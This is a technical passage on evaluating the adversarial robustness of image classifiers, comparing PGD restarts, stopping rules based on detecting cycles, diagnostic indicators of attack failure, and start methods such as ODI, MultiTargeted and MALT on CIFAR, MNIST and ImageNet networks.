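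Independent runs can repeat an earlier run's outcome. Suppose an allowed region has ten local maxima and each run is equally likely to end at any of them. Twenty runs reach $10(1-0.9^{20}) \approx 8.8$ different maxima on average, so about 11 of the runs end where an earlier one did. There are more repeats if most starts lead to the same maximum. Two runs can also reach the same outcome with different final pixels, for instance by approaching the same wrong class and stalling at the same loss. Uniform random starts make this likely because the network gives them similar logits. On one CIFAR-10 network, their logits were about a fifteenth as far apart as those of starts chosen in *Diversity can be Transferred* to have different logits.

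**Runs on inputs that cannot be broken.** These runs account for the most wasted computation in the worked example, and probably in most tests of good defences. On the ImageNet network above, 99.9% of the 29.1 million gradients went to images that survived. Some of those images may be breakable, but only an exact method could show which. The runs are wasted only in hindsight, because their failures also lower the estimated chance that a surviving image is breakable.

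The four kinds of waste overlap, so the savings from avoiding each one cannot be added together. If every failed run in the worked example stalls after 20 of its 100 steps, stopping runs when they stall saves 77% of the gradients. Skipping the unbreakable images would save 91%. Doing both saves 95%, because most of the stalled steps are on unbreakable images.

### Budgets that testers have used

In 2019, Gowal and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained networks with tuned PGD. On CIFAR-10, they used up to 180 runs of 1,000 steps per image and measured a robust accuracy of 44.51%. On MNIST, they used up to 1,800 runs of 1,000 steps per image and measured 88.21%. Each MNIST image that withstood every run therefore required 1.8 million gradient computations, for a total of about 16 billion across all such images.

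They also reported results for much smaller budgets on the same networks. On CIFAR-10, ten runs of 20 steps gave 45.18%, and a budget 900 times as large broke only 67 more of the 10,000 test images. On MNIST, 50 runs of 100 steps gave 89.03%, and a budget 360 times as large broke 82 more.

Recent budgets vary widely. *MemLoss* (2025) tested its networks with five runs of 40 steps and found that more steps or more runs lowered accuracy only slightly. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* used five runs of ten steps as its small budget and five runs of 200 steps as its large one. The winning entry in *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution* (2025) used 150 rounds of 20 parallel runs of 2,500 steps, or 7.5 million steps for each row of data. These runs were not independent, because many started from mixtures of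 the original data and earlier results.

On large datasets, even one long run is expensive. Doldo and colleagues equate a 1,000-step attack on ImageNet's test set with 100 epochs of training, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. This looks too high. Their figures imply 50,000 test images, so the attack needs at most 50 million gradients. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and

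$$\frac{50{,}000 \times 1{,}000}{1{,}280{,}000} \approx 39 \text{ epochs}.$$

Their attack used only 29.1 million gradients on the network above, or 23 epochs, because it skipped images the network already got wrong and stopped at each success. Still, twenty runs of this length could take up to 780 epochs, far more than training the network usually takes. Doldo and colleagues say that restarts are recommended but take so much computation that most papers leave them out.

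### Longer runs or more runs

A tester with a fixed budget of $B$ gradients per image can make $B/K$ runs of $K$ steps. A longer run has at least as good a chance of success, so write that chance as $p(K)$. The attack breaks the image with probability

$$1-\big(1-p(K)\big)^{B/K}.$$

When $p(K)$ is small, this is roughly $B \cdot p(K)/K$, so the best run length is the one with the highest chance of success per step. For example, an attack might have a budget of 2,000 gradients and an image with $p(20) = 0.03$, $p(100) = 0.05$ and $p(500) = 0.06$. A hundred runs of 20 steps would break the image 95% of the time, compared with 64% for twenty runs of 100 steps and 22% for four runs of 500 steps. But if another image needs 300 steps from any starting point, only the 500-step runs can break it.

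Computer scientists have studied the same choice for randomised algorithms in general. Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, gives the expected time to success when the algorithm restarts after a fixed cut-off, with no limit on the number of restarts. In the notation used here, it is

$$\frac{1-p(K)}{p(K)}\,K \;+\; \mathbb{E}[\text{steps in a run that succeeds within } K].$$

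The fraction is the average number of failed runs before the first success, and each failed run takes $K$ steps. With $p(100) = 0.05$ and successes that take three steps, the total is $19 \times 100 + 3 = 1{,}903$ steps. Failed runs account for nearly all of these steps, so a shorter cut-off would greatly reduce the total if it left $p$ unchanged.

Lorenz notes that restarts always help when the expected time without them is infinite, provided that some runs succeed. This applies to a breakable image on which some PGD runs get stuck permanently. The best cut-off for each run depends on how long successful runs take, which the tester usually doesn't know. A strategy by Luby and colleagues works without this information. It mixes many short runs with a few increasingly long ones, and its expected time exceeds the best possible by only a logarithmic factor. These results don't help a tester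 decide when to give up on an image, because they assume that some run will eventually succeed.

The measurements suggest that whether restarts are more effective than a longer run depends on the network. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. One run of 20 steps reduced accuracy to 47.04%, one run of 100 steps reduced it to 45.29%, and ten runs of 20 steps reduced it to 45.21%. The 100-step run did almost as well as the ten short runs with half as many steps in total.

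Restarts seem to matter more on MNIST. When Chiang and colleagues lengthened a single MNIST run from 100 steps to 500, accuracy fell only from 92.52% to 91.91%. Mądry and colleagues had reduced their MNIST network's accuracy to 90.4% with twenty runs of 40 steps. Gowal and colleagues found that this network is far from linear around the test images, and suggest that an attack therefore needs more starts to avoid poor local maxima.

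They advise increasing both steps and runs when computation is plentiful. On a limited budget, they say the right balance is unclear, except that tuning should be done with a single run before adding restarts. During that tuning, it would be sensible to check whether doubling the steps still breaks more images, because if a run is too short, each restart will also stop too early.

### What independence is good for

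Independent runs don't depend on each other, so a tester with enough processors can do all twenty at once and wait no longer than for one. Parallel runs can also use Luby's strategy, and running it separately on each processor is theoretically optimal, according to *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (2025). But if the other runs continue after one succeeds, the worked example takes 2 million gradients instead of 1.21 million.

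Independent starts also carry over no bias from earlier runs. They can still all fail because they share a loss and a step rule, but choosing starts from past results adds another common cause of failure. If early runs all move toward a wrong class that the image can never reach, a method that uses their results may keep returning to that class, while a fresh random start has the same chance of success as before.

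Twenty failures on an image rule out, with 95% confidence, any per-run success probability $p$ above about 14%, because $(1-0.14)^{20} \approx 0.05$. After 100 failures, the limit is 3%. If every image gets all $R$ runs, a tester can also estimate how many new images the final run broke by dividing the number of images that exactly one run broke by $R$. This gives the expected number because the single success was equally likely to come in any of the runs. In the worked example, about 19 images break exactly once in twenty runs, so the twentieth run adds about one. These calculations are not valid as they stand if runs influence each other.

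### The argument for reusing failed runs

The case against independent restarts has three premises:

1. Failed runs contain usable information.
2. Using this information costs less than it saves.
3. Using it does not narrow the search so much that the attack loses successes.

A failed run of 100 steps computes 100 gradients and a set of logits at each point. These show which wrong class came closest, whether the loss was still rising at the end, and where the run got stuck. Independent restarts use only the fact that the run failed. The other information might help later runs, but it may be of little use if the network's gradients are misleading, because the record of the run is then misleading too.

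The cost can be compared with the benefit directly. If a method spends $c$ extra gradients on each run and raises the chance of success from a small $p$ to $p'$, it beats plain restarts when

$$\frac{p'}{K+c} > \frac{p}{K}.$$

Adding two gradients to a 100-step run reduces the expected total computation only if $p$ rises from 5% to above 5.1%. On a ten-step run, $p$ would have to rise above 6%. The method may also need memory for its records, and each run may have to wait for the previous one to finish, which would prevent them from running in parallel.

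The premise about lost successes is the hardest to check, because attacks fail both when the search has become too narrow and when the network is robust. Suppose the tester in the worked example assumes that images which survive three runs can't be broken, and stops attacking them. This saves 81% of the gradients. It also misses about 25 images that the remaining runs would have broken, so the measured robust accuracy is 59.3% instead of 56.8%. This 2.5-point difference is larger than the 2.3-point difference between adversarial training with and without logit pairing after 10,000 runs on MNIST.

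## What a failed run reveals and when to stop it

The record of a run could help a tester decide whether to continue it, and whether to repair the attack before restarting it. In one situation the record proves that continuing is pointless, but otherwise it gives only an estimate of whether continuing would help.

### Runs that go round in circles

PGD with a fixed step size sometimes returns to a point it has already visited. From then on it repeats the same steps for ever. Doldo and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule, in which the attack remembers every change $\delta$ it has made to the image and stops if one comes up again:

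```
seen = empty set;  delta = 0
for k = 1 to K:
    delta = project(delta + alpha * sign(gradient of L at x + delta))
    if the network's prediction for x + delta is not y:  stop, x is broken
    if delta is in seen:  stop, this run has failed
    add delta to seen
```

The run in the two-pixel example from the beginning ends in such a cycle. After two steps it is at $(0.60, 0.27)$. The third step moves it to $(0.60, 0.21)$ and the fourth back to $(0.60, 0.27)$, where the rule stops the run. Doldo and colleagues illustrate a similar case in two dimensions, where the gradient points towards an adversarial example just outside the allowed region and the run alternates between two points on the edge, on either side of the best point.

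The proof is short. Write one step of the attack as $\delta^{k+1} = F(\delta^k)$. If $\delta^k = \delta^j$ for some earlier $j$, then

$$\delta^{k+1} = F(\delta^k) = F(\delta^j) = \delta^{j+1},$$

and the same holds for every later step. The run can only revisit points that the attack has already checked, and none of them changed the prediction. Stopping gives exactly the same result as continuing.

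Stopping a run when it returns to an earlier point works only if the current point alone determines the next one. A network that adds random noise to its computation can give a different gradient on the second visit, so the run may leave the loop. A smaller step size may also lead out of the loop, which is one reason APGD lowers its step size when progress stalls. With momentum, each move includes part of the previous move, so the next point depends on the last two. A tester would then have to see the same two consecutive points again before stopping.

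Even when the proof applies, it covers only one run, and a different start may still break the image.

With steps of $\epsilon/4$ from the unaltered image, a pixel can take only about nine values, so the number of possible changes is finite and every failed run must eventually cycle. A CIFAR-10 image has $9^{3072}$ such changes, so a cycle could take a very long time to form. Cycles are useful only because they turn out to form much sooner. They are probably rare in attacks that measure changes by the $\ell_2$ norm, because these attacks step along the gradient itself instead of its signs, so their pixel values aren't limited to a small set.

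Storing the change at each of 1,000 steps would take about 600 megabytes per image, since an ImageNet network typically takes 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 values. Doldo and colleagues instead store a hash, a short code computed from the change. Their fast version multiplies the change by a fixed random vector to get a single number, and moves only that number from the graphics processor to the main processor.

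Two different changes can give the same number by chance. If the attack stores the number at 32-bit precision, this could happen in a few per cent of 1,000-step runs, which each contain about 500,000 pairs of points. A false match would matter only if the run would have succeeded later. A cautious tester could continue for one more lap of the supposed cycle to check that it repeats.

### How much the rule saves

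Doldo and colleagues attacked twelve defended networks from RobustBench with up to 1,000 steps per image. Robust accuracy was the same with and without the rule on all twelve. Both versions of the attack stopped at the first success, so the savings below come from the rule alone. The unlabelled-data network is a CIFAR-10 defence from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

| Network | Robust accuracy | Steps saved | Time saved | Median steps on a surviving image |
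|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.15% | 90.8% | 90.5% | 82 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 55.03% | 41.7% | 40.4% | 578 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 59.61% | 96.4% | 93.2% | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, unlabelled-data network | 62.01% | 45.8% | 35.4% | 442 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 48.19% | 96.2% | 96.1% | 34 |
| CIFAR-100, a network that rarely cycled | 44.93% | 1.7% | −1.9% | 1,000 |

The rule saved about 90% of the attack's steps on four of the five ImageNet networks. On two of the four CIFAR-100 networks it saved more than 95%. It saved less than 2% on the other two because most of their surviving images never cycled, for reasons that are unclear. The attack took 2% longer on those two, since it still had to compute and compare the hashes, but that slowdown is small for a rule that often makes a test ten times as fast.

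The large savings depend on the limit of 1,000 steps. With a limit of 100, the rule saved 20% to 60% on several networks. With runs of 20 steps, which many testers use, it would save very little, because even on the ResNet-18 a typical failed run takes 33 steps to cycle.

The tester can also use the saved steps for restarts. Doldo and colleagues allowed 500 gradients per image and jumped to a new random start whenever a run began to cycle. On the ResNet-18, robust accuracy fell from 59.61% to 59.34%. The attack computed 2,967,000 gradients on the images that survived, compared with 208,299 when it stopped at the first cycle. A failed run on this network lasted about 35 steps, so each surviving image got about 14 runs. The extra runs broke 27 more images out of 10,000, which works out to about 100,000 extra gradients for each.

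This is an inefficient use of gradients compared with stopping, but it is better than standard PGD with the same budget. A single 500-step run would have used as many gradients and left accuracy at 59.61%. The six other CIFAR networks gave similar results. Jumping broke at most 34 more images on any of them, and no additional images on the two that rarely cycled.

On the unlabelled-data network, waiting for a cycle seems to have wasted steps. Jumping after each cycle gave 61.92%. Croce and Hein had attacked the same network with the same loss, step size and budget, but made five runs of 100 steps, and measured 61.86%. The difference is only six images, and the two teams used different code. But the jumping attack did no better, probably because runs on this network often take hundreds of steps to cycle, so most images got few new starts.

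### A disagreement about Auto-PGD

Doldo and colleagues also conclude that fixed-step PGD is often a stronger attack than APGD, but their APGD figures are hard to believe. On the unlabelled-data network, they report a robust accuracy of 69.35% under APGD and 62.02% under PGD. Croce and Hein measured 61.47% with APGD on the same network, using the same cross-entropy loss, $\epsilon$ and total of 500 steps over five runs. They measured 61.74% with a single APGD run of 100 steps.

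The networks appear to be the same, since both teams report 89.69% accuracy on unaltered images and their figures for ordinary PGD agree to within 0.2 points. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) reports 59% with APGD on a sample of 100 images. The error for that sample is about five points, so the 59% result fits Croce and Hein's figure much better than it fits 69.35%.

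Something probably went wrong when Doldo and colleagues ran APGD, although they say they used the standard code unmodified. APGD also did about 11 points worse than PGD on three of their other six networks, and the two attacks were within about a point of each other on the remaining three. Croce and Hein's larger comparison, in which APGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of 43 networks, is the safer guide. A problem with the APGD runs wouldn't affect the savings from cycle detection, which come from comparing PGD with itself.

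### Stopping without proof

A tester who doesn't need proof can stop sooner. Doldo and colleagues suggest watching the angle between the signs of successive gradients, which settles to a constant when a run cycles. In one cycle of length two, its cosine settled near 0.7. If a fraction $f$ of the signs change at each step, the cosine is $1 - 2f$, so about 15% of the pixels were moving back and forth. The other 85% had the same gradient sign at every step but didn't move, so they were already at their limits. Doldo and colleagues did not use this signal to stop runs because they wanted results identical to PGD's.

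Stopping early by mistake may cost less than it seems if a restart follows. Suppose a rule shortens the average run from $K$ steps to $K'$, but also cuts off a fraction $q$ of the runs that would have succeeded. When the chance of success per run is small, the rule improves the attack if

$$\frac{K'}{K} < 1 - q.$$

For example, if a 100-step run breaks an image 5% of the time, twenty runs use 2,000 gradients and break it 64% of the time. If a stopping rule shortens the average run to 30 steps but loses a fifth of the successes, each run succeeds 4% of the time. The same 2,000 gradients then allow 66 runs, and at least one succeeds 93% of the time.

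Stopping runs early is risky because the lost successes may all belong to the same images, those that need a long run from any start. Successful runs on the twelve networks took only three to eight steps on average, but this is only weak evidence that such images are rare, because easy images dominate the average and restarts matter mainly for borderline ones. Ranking images by their loss and dropping the hardest is riskier still, because a dropped image gets no further starts.

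### Finding out why a run failed

Neither stopping rules nor restarts help if the attack itself is flawed. Pintor and colleagues devised six indicators for detecting such flaws, with a fix for each.

| Symptom | How to measure it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Compute the gradient as if the faulty component passed its input through unchanged |
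| Unstable loss | At 100 random points within a distance of 0.001, the loss differs by at least 10% on average | Average over many nearby points |
| Discarded success | The run passed through an adversarial example but returned a different point | Return the best point found |
| Unfinished run | The best loss was still rising noticeably in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Wrong target | The result fools a simplified copy of the network but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
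| Failure without limits | The run fails even with no limit on the size of the change | Change the loss |

To decide whether a run is unfinished, let $B_k$ be the highest loss in the first $k$ steps of an $n$-step run. The indicator fires when

$$\frac{B_n - B_{n-10}}{B_n - B_0} \ge 0.01.$$

If the best loss rose from 0.20 to 0.70 over the whole run, and 0.02 of that gain came in the last ten steps, the ratio is 0.02/0.50, or 4%, and the run stopped too soon. A run that cycled for its last ten steps without raising the best loss has a ratio of zero.

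Running the checks in the following order keeps the added computation small in a test with thousands of images. Before attacking, the tester looks for missing gradients and an unstable loss on ten random images, since either problem would make the full attack useless. The next three symptoms appear in the attack's results, and the tester repeats the attack only on the affected images. If the attack still fails and none of the checks has found a problem, the tester attacks ten images with no limit on how much they can be changed.

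Pintor and colleagues applied it to seven defences, using 100 images for each. Robust accuracy fell sharply every time.

| Defence | Original test | Repaired test | Main repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Use logits, avoiding probabilities that round to 0 or 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% | Average over 2,000 nearby points, take more steps |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% | Average over nearby points, take more steps |
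| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Take 100 steps instead of 10 |
| A detector of adversarial inputs | 77% | 1% | Take 100 steps instead of 50, rescale the gradient |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | Treat compression as if it left the image unchanged |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | Take more steps, avoid the class for rejected inputs |

Ensemble diversity is the clearest case for examining a failed run before restarting it. Every run had stopped too soon, and a restart of the same length would have too. With ninety more steps, the attack succeeded on every remaining image.

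The indicators also helped distinguish good choices of loss from bad ones. Against defensive distillation, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 99% and triggered two indicators, while APGD with the DLR loss reduced accuracy to zero and triggered none. Against the detector, cross-entropy was the better loss. It reduced accuracy to 3% and triggered no indicators, while DLR left accuracy at 68% and failed on seven of ten images even with no limit on how much it could change them.

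These results are weaker evidence of how well the indicators work on a new defence. Pintor and colleagues chose six of the seven defences because earlier work had shown that the original tests were wrong. Their only controls were two networks, an undefended one and an adversarially trained one, and neither triggered any indicator.

They then ran APGD on six more published defences and got a warning on every one, because some images withstood the attack even with no limit on the change. They call all six evaluations unreliable, which may be too harsh. One of the six is the unlabelled-data network, where four images out of ten withstood the unlimited attack. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 59.53%, close to the 55% to 59% that Pintor and colleagues measured on their small sample. They did not build the adapted attacks that would show whether a better loss breaks many more images.

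The indicators can also miss a failed attack. Ma and colleagues studied defences with imbalanced gradients, which looked far more robust under PGD than they were. But PGD succeeded on every image when the size of its changes was not limited, so the last indicator would not have fired. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known bugs but cannot show that none are left. An indicator that fires is a good reason to investigate before restarting, but the tester learns much less when none fires.

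### Can a short run predict a longer one?

Ideally, a tester could tell from an attack's first few steps on an image whether a longer attack would succeed. Two studies from 2026 examine the record of short attacks with a similar aim.

Durgule recorded 20-step runs on 3,000 images of clothing for each of three small networks. Two of these had undergone adversarial training, one with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the other with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Against attacks with $\epsilon = 0.2$, their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%, yet their average loss curves looked much alike and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, and that the step at which a network first misclassifies each image separates the networks better.

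The evidence for this is weak. Durgule recorded the loss curves at $\epsilon = 0.1$, where the two networks have nearly the same robust accuracy (72.98% and 75.26%), so one would expect the curves to be similar. The step of first failure also can't predict whether an image will break, because the tester learns it only when the image breaks.

Durgule measured the cosine between successive gradients at the start of a run. It averaged 0.76 on the network trained with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 0.20 on the other network, although the two were about equally robust to this attack. Steady gradients are therefore not a reliable sign that a run is about to succeed.

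*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* directly tests whether a ten-step attack predicts the result of a 200-step attack, using 42 pretrained encoders with a simple classifier added to each. The share of images that survive ten steps is a poor predictor of the share that survive 200. Survival for one encoder, ViT-B/16, fell from 60.1% after ten steps to 8.4% after 200, while survival for another, DINO ViT-S/16, fell by only two percentage points.

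The study measures how far the attack lowers the margin, which here means the true class's logit minus that of its closest rival on the unaltered image. Let $M$ be the margin before the attack. Let $P$ be the largest drop that the gradient at the unaltered image predicts, assuming the margin falls in a straight line. A single full-sized step achieves a drop of $D_1$, and the best result of a $k$-step attack is a drop of $D_k$. Dividing by $P$ gives three numbers:

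$$\lambda = \frac{M}{P}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{P - D_1}{P}, \qquad \rho_k = \frac{D_k - D_1}{P}.$$

The slack $\lambda$ is the size of the original margin. The shortfall $\kappa$ measures how much less the single step achieved than the gradient predicted. The drift $\rho_k$ measures how much more the full attack achieved than the single step. The remaining margin, also divided by $P$, is

$$m_k = \frac{M - D_k}{P} = \lambda + \kappa - 1 - \rho_k,$$

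and the image survives if this is positive.

Suppose that $M = 3$, $P = 2$ and $D_1 = 1.6$, and that ten steps achieve a drop of 2.6. Then $\lambda = 1.5$, $\kappa = 0.2$ and the drift $\rho_{10} = 0.5$, which leaves a margin of 0.2, so the attack fails. Now suppose that 200 steps achieve a drop of 3.2. $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ don't depend on the number of steps, but the drift $\rho_{200}$ is 0.8, so the margin falls to −0.1 and the attack succeeds.

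High drift means the attack gained a lot by turning away from its initial direction, so further turns may gain more. Across the 42 encoders, median drift after ten steps had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later loss of accuracy. Survival after ten steps had a correlation of −0.006, no better than chance. On 11 encoders kept aside for checking, the correlation for drift was 0.88. If a tester could run the long attack on only 11 of the 42, choosing those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17 that lose at least 20 points, while choosing those with the best survival would find five.

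Prediction for individual images is less accurate but still far better than guessing. Of 21,636 cases in which an image survived ten steps, the attack succeeded in 7,896 at 200 steps. The study scored each case by its drift minus its remaining margin. When a case in which the attack later succeeded is compared with one in which it did not, the successful case has the higher score 82% of the time. This is good enough to decide which images to attack first, but a tester who dropped all the low-scoring images would miss some successes.

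The safest images to drop are those with both low shortfall and low drift. On these, the single step did about as well as the gradient predicted and further steps added little, so the margin probably falls almost linearly and there is probably no better direction to find. In a group of five encoders, 478 such images had survived 200 steps, and 500 steps broke none of them. When shortfall and drift were both high, 500 steps broke 79 of 283 images.

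Most of these encoders had no adversarial training, and the attacks used small changes, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, whereas Croce and Hein used $\epsilon = 3$ for ImageNet networks. On the four adversarially trained encoders in the study, which are the most like the networks testers usually attack, the longer attack broke no more images than the short one, so there were no extra successes for the drift to predict. There might be some with a larger $\epsilon$, where more images are borderline.

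## Starting points that differ in the network's output

Runs from uniform random starts often repeat one another because the network gives those starts nearly the same logits. Testers can avoid much of this repetition by choosing starts whose logits differ.

Starting points that differ in the network's output add variety to the attack, but none of the methods below uses anything that an earlier run found. At most, they go through a list of classes in order, so a tester can still do all the runs at once.

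### Output Diversified Initialization

The best-known method is Output Diversified Initialization (ODI), from *Diversity can be Transferred*. Each run draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class. These weights form a vector $w$, which is a random direction in the space of logits. Starting from a uniform random point, the run then climbs the weighted sum of the logits:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\, w^{\top} z(x^k))\big).$$

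Two steps of size $\eta = \epsilon$ are usually enough, since together they can move a pixel from one end of its range to the other. Ordinary PGD then starts from the resulting point. The next run draws a new $w$.

Suppose a network has three classes and one input value, which the attack can change by any $\delta$ between −1 and 1. Class 0 is the true class, and the logits are

$$z_0 = 0, \qquad z_1 = 0.1\delta - 0.2, \qquad z_2 = -1.9\delta - 1.8.$$

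Class 1 never overtakes the true class, but class 2 does when $\delta$ is below about −0.95. As $\delta$ increases from −1, the margin loss falls until $\delta = -0.8$ and then rises slowly until $\delta = 1$. Plain PGD therefore succeeds only if it starts below −0.8, which happens in 10% of runs.

With ODI, the weighted sum has slope $0.1w_1 - 1.9w_2$. If $w = (0.3, -0.5, 0.4)$, the slope is −0.81, and two steps of size 1 take any start to $\delta = -1$, where the prediction is already wrong. If $w = (0.3, 0.6, -0.2)$, the slope is +0.44, and the run ends at $\delta = 1$ and fails. ODI succeeds half the time because $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely and give opposite slopes.

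A random direction can also lower the success rate. If the lowest point of the margin loss were at 0.8 instead of −0.8, plain PGD would succeed from 90% of starts, while ODI would still succeed only half the time. On real networks, the first ODI run sometimes succeeds on fewer images than the first plain run. ODI overtakes plain PGD as runs are added, because the remaining images are mostly ones on which plain starts rarely succeed. ODI is therefore a poor choice for a tester who can do only one run.

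To measure variety, *Diversity can be Transferred* generated ten starts for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. The mean distance between the logits of two starts for the same image was 6.41 with ODI and 0.38 with uniform sampling. Taking two PGD steps from the uniform starts raised the mean distance only to 0.43. The variety of ODI's starts therefore comes from the random direction, not just from moving the point twice.

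The study then compared the attacks at equal computation by running PGD for two fewer steps whenever it used ODI. Every attack made 20 runs per image and maximised the margin loss. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Network | Steps per run | Uniform starts | ODI starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 images | 50 | 43.5% | 42.3% |

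On CIFAR-10, ODI broke about 160 more images out of 10,000 using the same number of gradients, and repeated trials varied by only about two images. The number and size of the steps in the first phase hardly matter. Across ten combinations, with 2 to 16 steps, mean accuracy on a similar network stayed between 44.42% and 44.47%.

A tuned version lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network to 44.00% with 20 runs of 150 steps. The previous best was 44.03%, which the study lists as a MultiTargeted attack with 180 runs of 1,000 steps. MultiTargeted alone gave 44.05% at that budget, and the 44.03% came from a version that also used the margin loss and made 200 runs. The difference of three images means little, but the tuned attack needed at most 3,000 gradients per image, compared with 180,000 for the listed budget.

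Some of that saving comes from better step sizes, because the tuned attack began with steps of $\epsilon$ and shrank them by a factor of 100. The untuned result is therefore better evidence for ODI itself. The untuned attack reached 44.45% with at most 400 gradients per image, slightly better than the 44.51% that tuned PGD reached from uniform starts with 180,000 gradients per image.

ODI also helps against feature scattering, one of the defences with imbalanced gradients that restarts had seemed unable to weaken. With 20 runs of 20 steps, uniform starts left its accuracy at 56.49%, while ODI starts reduced it to 39.52%. AutoAttack reduces it to about 36.6%. ODI probably helps because its first two steps follow a random mixture of logits, so the dominant term in the margin loss no longer determines where the run goes. Margin decomposition does something similar in its first stage.

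In that test, feature scattering fell from third to last among six defences. ODI lowered the accuracy of the other five by 0.8 to 4.5 points.

### One run for each wrong class

MultiTargeted, the attack by Gowal and colleagues, aims each run at a different wrong class instead of choosing a random direction. In ODI's terms, a run aimed at class $t$ uses a weight of 1 for that class, −1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, and keeps this direction throughout. In the three-class example, the run aimed at class 2 always succeeds, so two runs, one for each wrong class, always break the image. Two ODI runs break it 75% of the time, and two plain runs 19%.

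Working through a list of target classes also prevents repeats. With ten classes, nine runs target each of the nine wrong classes once. With random targets, nine runs would cover only about six of them on average.

Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with tuned PGD on four CIFAR-10 networks, giving both attacks the same number of gradient evaluations. PGD soon stopped improving as they added restarts. MultiTargeted did better on all four networks, and on three it was already clearly ahead when it targeted only the two most likely wrong classes. On the network trained by Mądry and colleagues, one MultiTargeted run per class found adversarial examples for more images than hundreds of plain PGD runs did.

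MultiTargeted also changed a comparison between two ImageNet networks, a standard one and one with extra blocks meant to remove adversarial noise. Plain PGD made the second look more robust, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues suggest that plain PGD is weaker against the second network because it has fewer reachable wrong classes.

MNIST is the exception. With the same budget of 1.8 million gradients per image, tuned PGD left accuracy at 88.21% and MultiTargeted at 88.43%. ODI also gained little on MNIST. *Diversity can be Transferred* suggests that the MNIST network has fewer non-linear operations, so varied pixels already produce varied logits.

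But Gowal and colleagues had found that this MNIST network was far from linear. They collected the gradients of the logits at a hundred random points around each of ten test images. On the CIFAR-10 networks the gradients lay mostly along a few common directions, as they would if the logits were nearly linear, but on this MNIST network they did not. The allowed region is also much larger on MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.3$. Poor local maxima are therefore the more likely reason. MultiTargeted worked better on a smaller MNIST network that was closer to linear.

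Croce and Hein found the same divide when they chose the attacks for AutoAttack. They compared five random restarts of APGD on the DLR loss with one targeted run for each of nine classes. The targeted runs lowered accuracy more than the restarts did in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but less on six of nine MNIST networks. The targeted attack had the advantage of nine runs against five, but four extra random restarts are unlikely to explain the largest gaps, of around 12 points, which occurred on feature scattering and two other defences with imbalanced gradients.

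ODI is so similar to MultiTargeted that its directions may not need to be random. *Diversity can be Transferred* tested this by taking the first two steps towards a chosen class and then continuing with ordinary PGD. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 44.33%, compared with 44.45% for random directions, and the attack was also slightly stronger on MNIST and ImageNet. For PGD, it seems to be enough for different runs to start towards different classes.

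ODI's random directions worked better than starts aimed at a class for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. On ImageNet, the average change was 1.32 with ODI, 1.58 with plain random starts and 2.30 with starts aimed at a class.

### Choosing which classes to target

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so targeting every wrong class would take 999 runs per image. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. But a class with a high logit may be hard to reach if its logit barely changes when the pixels do.

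Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, rank the classes by estimated distance instead. If the logits were linear, a change of $\ell_2$ length $r$ could shrink the gap between the true class and class $t$ by at most $r$ times the length of the difference between their gradients. The shortest change that closes the gap therefore has length

$$s_t = \frac{z_y - z_t}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_t\|_2}.$$

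The numerator is how far the attack has to go and the denominator is how fast it can get there. Suppose class A trails the true class by 1 and the denominator is 2, while class B trails by 3 and the denominator is 10. Class A has the higher logit, but its score is 0.5 and class B's is 0.3, so MALT attacks class B first. (For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the exact linear rule would divide by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference.)

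MALT computes this score for the 100 classes with the highest logits and then runs targeted APGD on the nine with the lowest scores. Scoring all 1,000 classes on one ImageNet network gave the same robust accuracy, 59.84%.

The ranking uses gradients only at the unaltered image, so it is reliable only if the gradients change little across the allowed region. Melamed and colleagues proved that they change little in certain directions for a simple two-layer network whose training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. For large defended networks, they moved from each image to the edge of the region in 100 small steps and measured how much the gradient changed relative to its original size. It hardly changed in random directions and changed more along the gradient, though a linear approximation still predicted the logits fairly well there.

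The approximation was worse on an image that AutoAttack had failed to break, and Melamed and colleagues suspect this is typical of difficult images. If so, the ranking is least accurate on the images for which testers most need extra runs.

MALT needs at most 1,900 forward and backward passes in total per image, while AutoAttack needs up to 9,727. In timed tests, MALT was about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100. It broke every image that AutoAttack broke, plus up to three more out of 5,000 on ImageNet and up to seven more out of 10,000 on CIFAR-100. For some of these extra images, the target class that worked ranked far down by logit, once 52nd.

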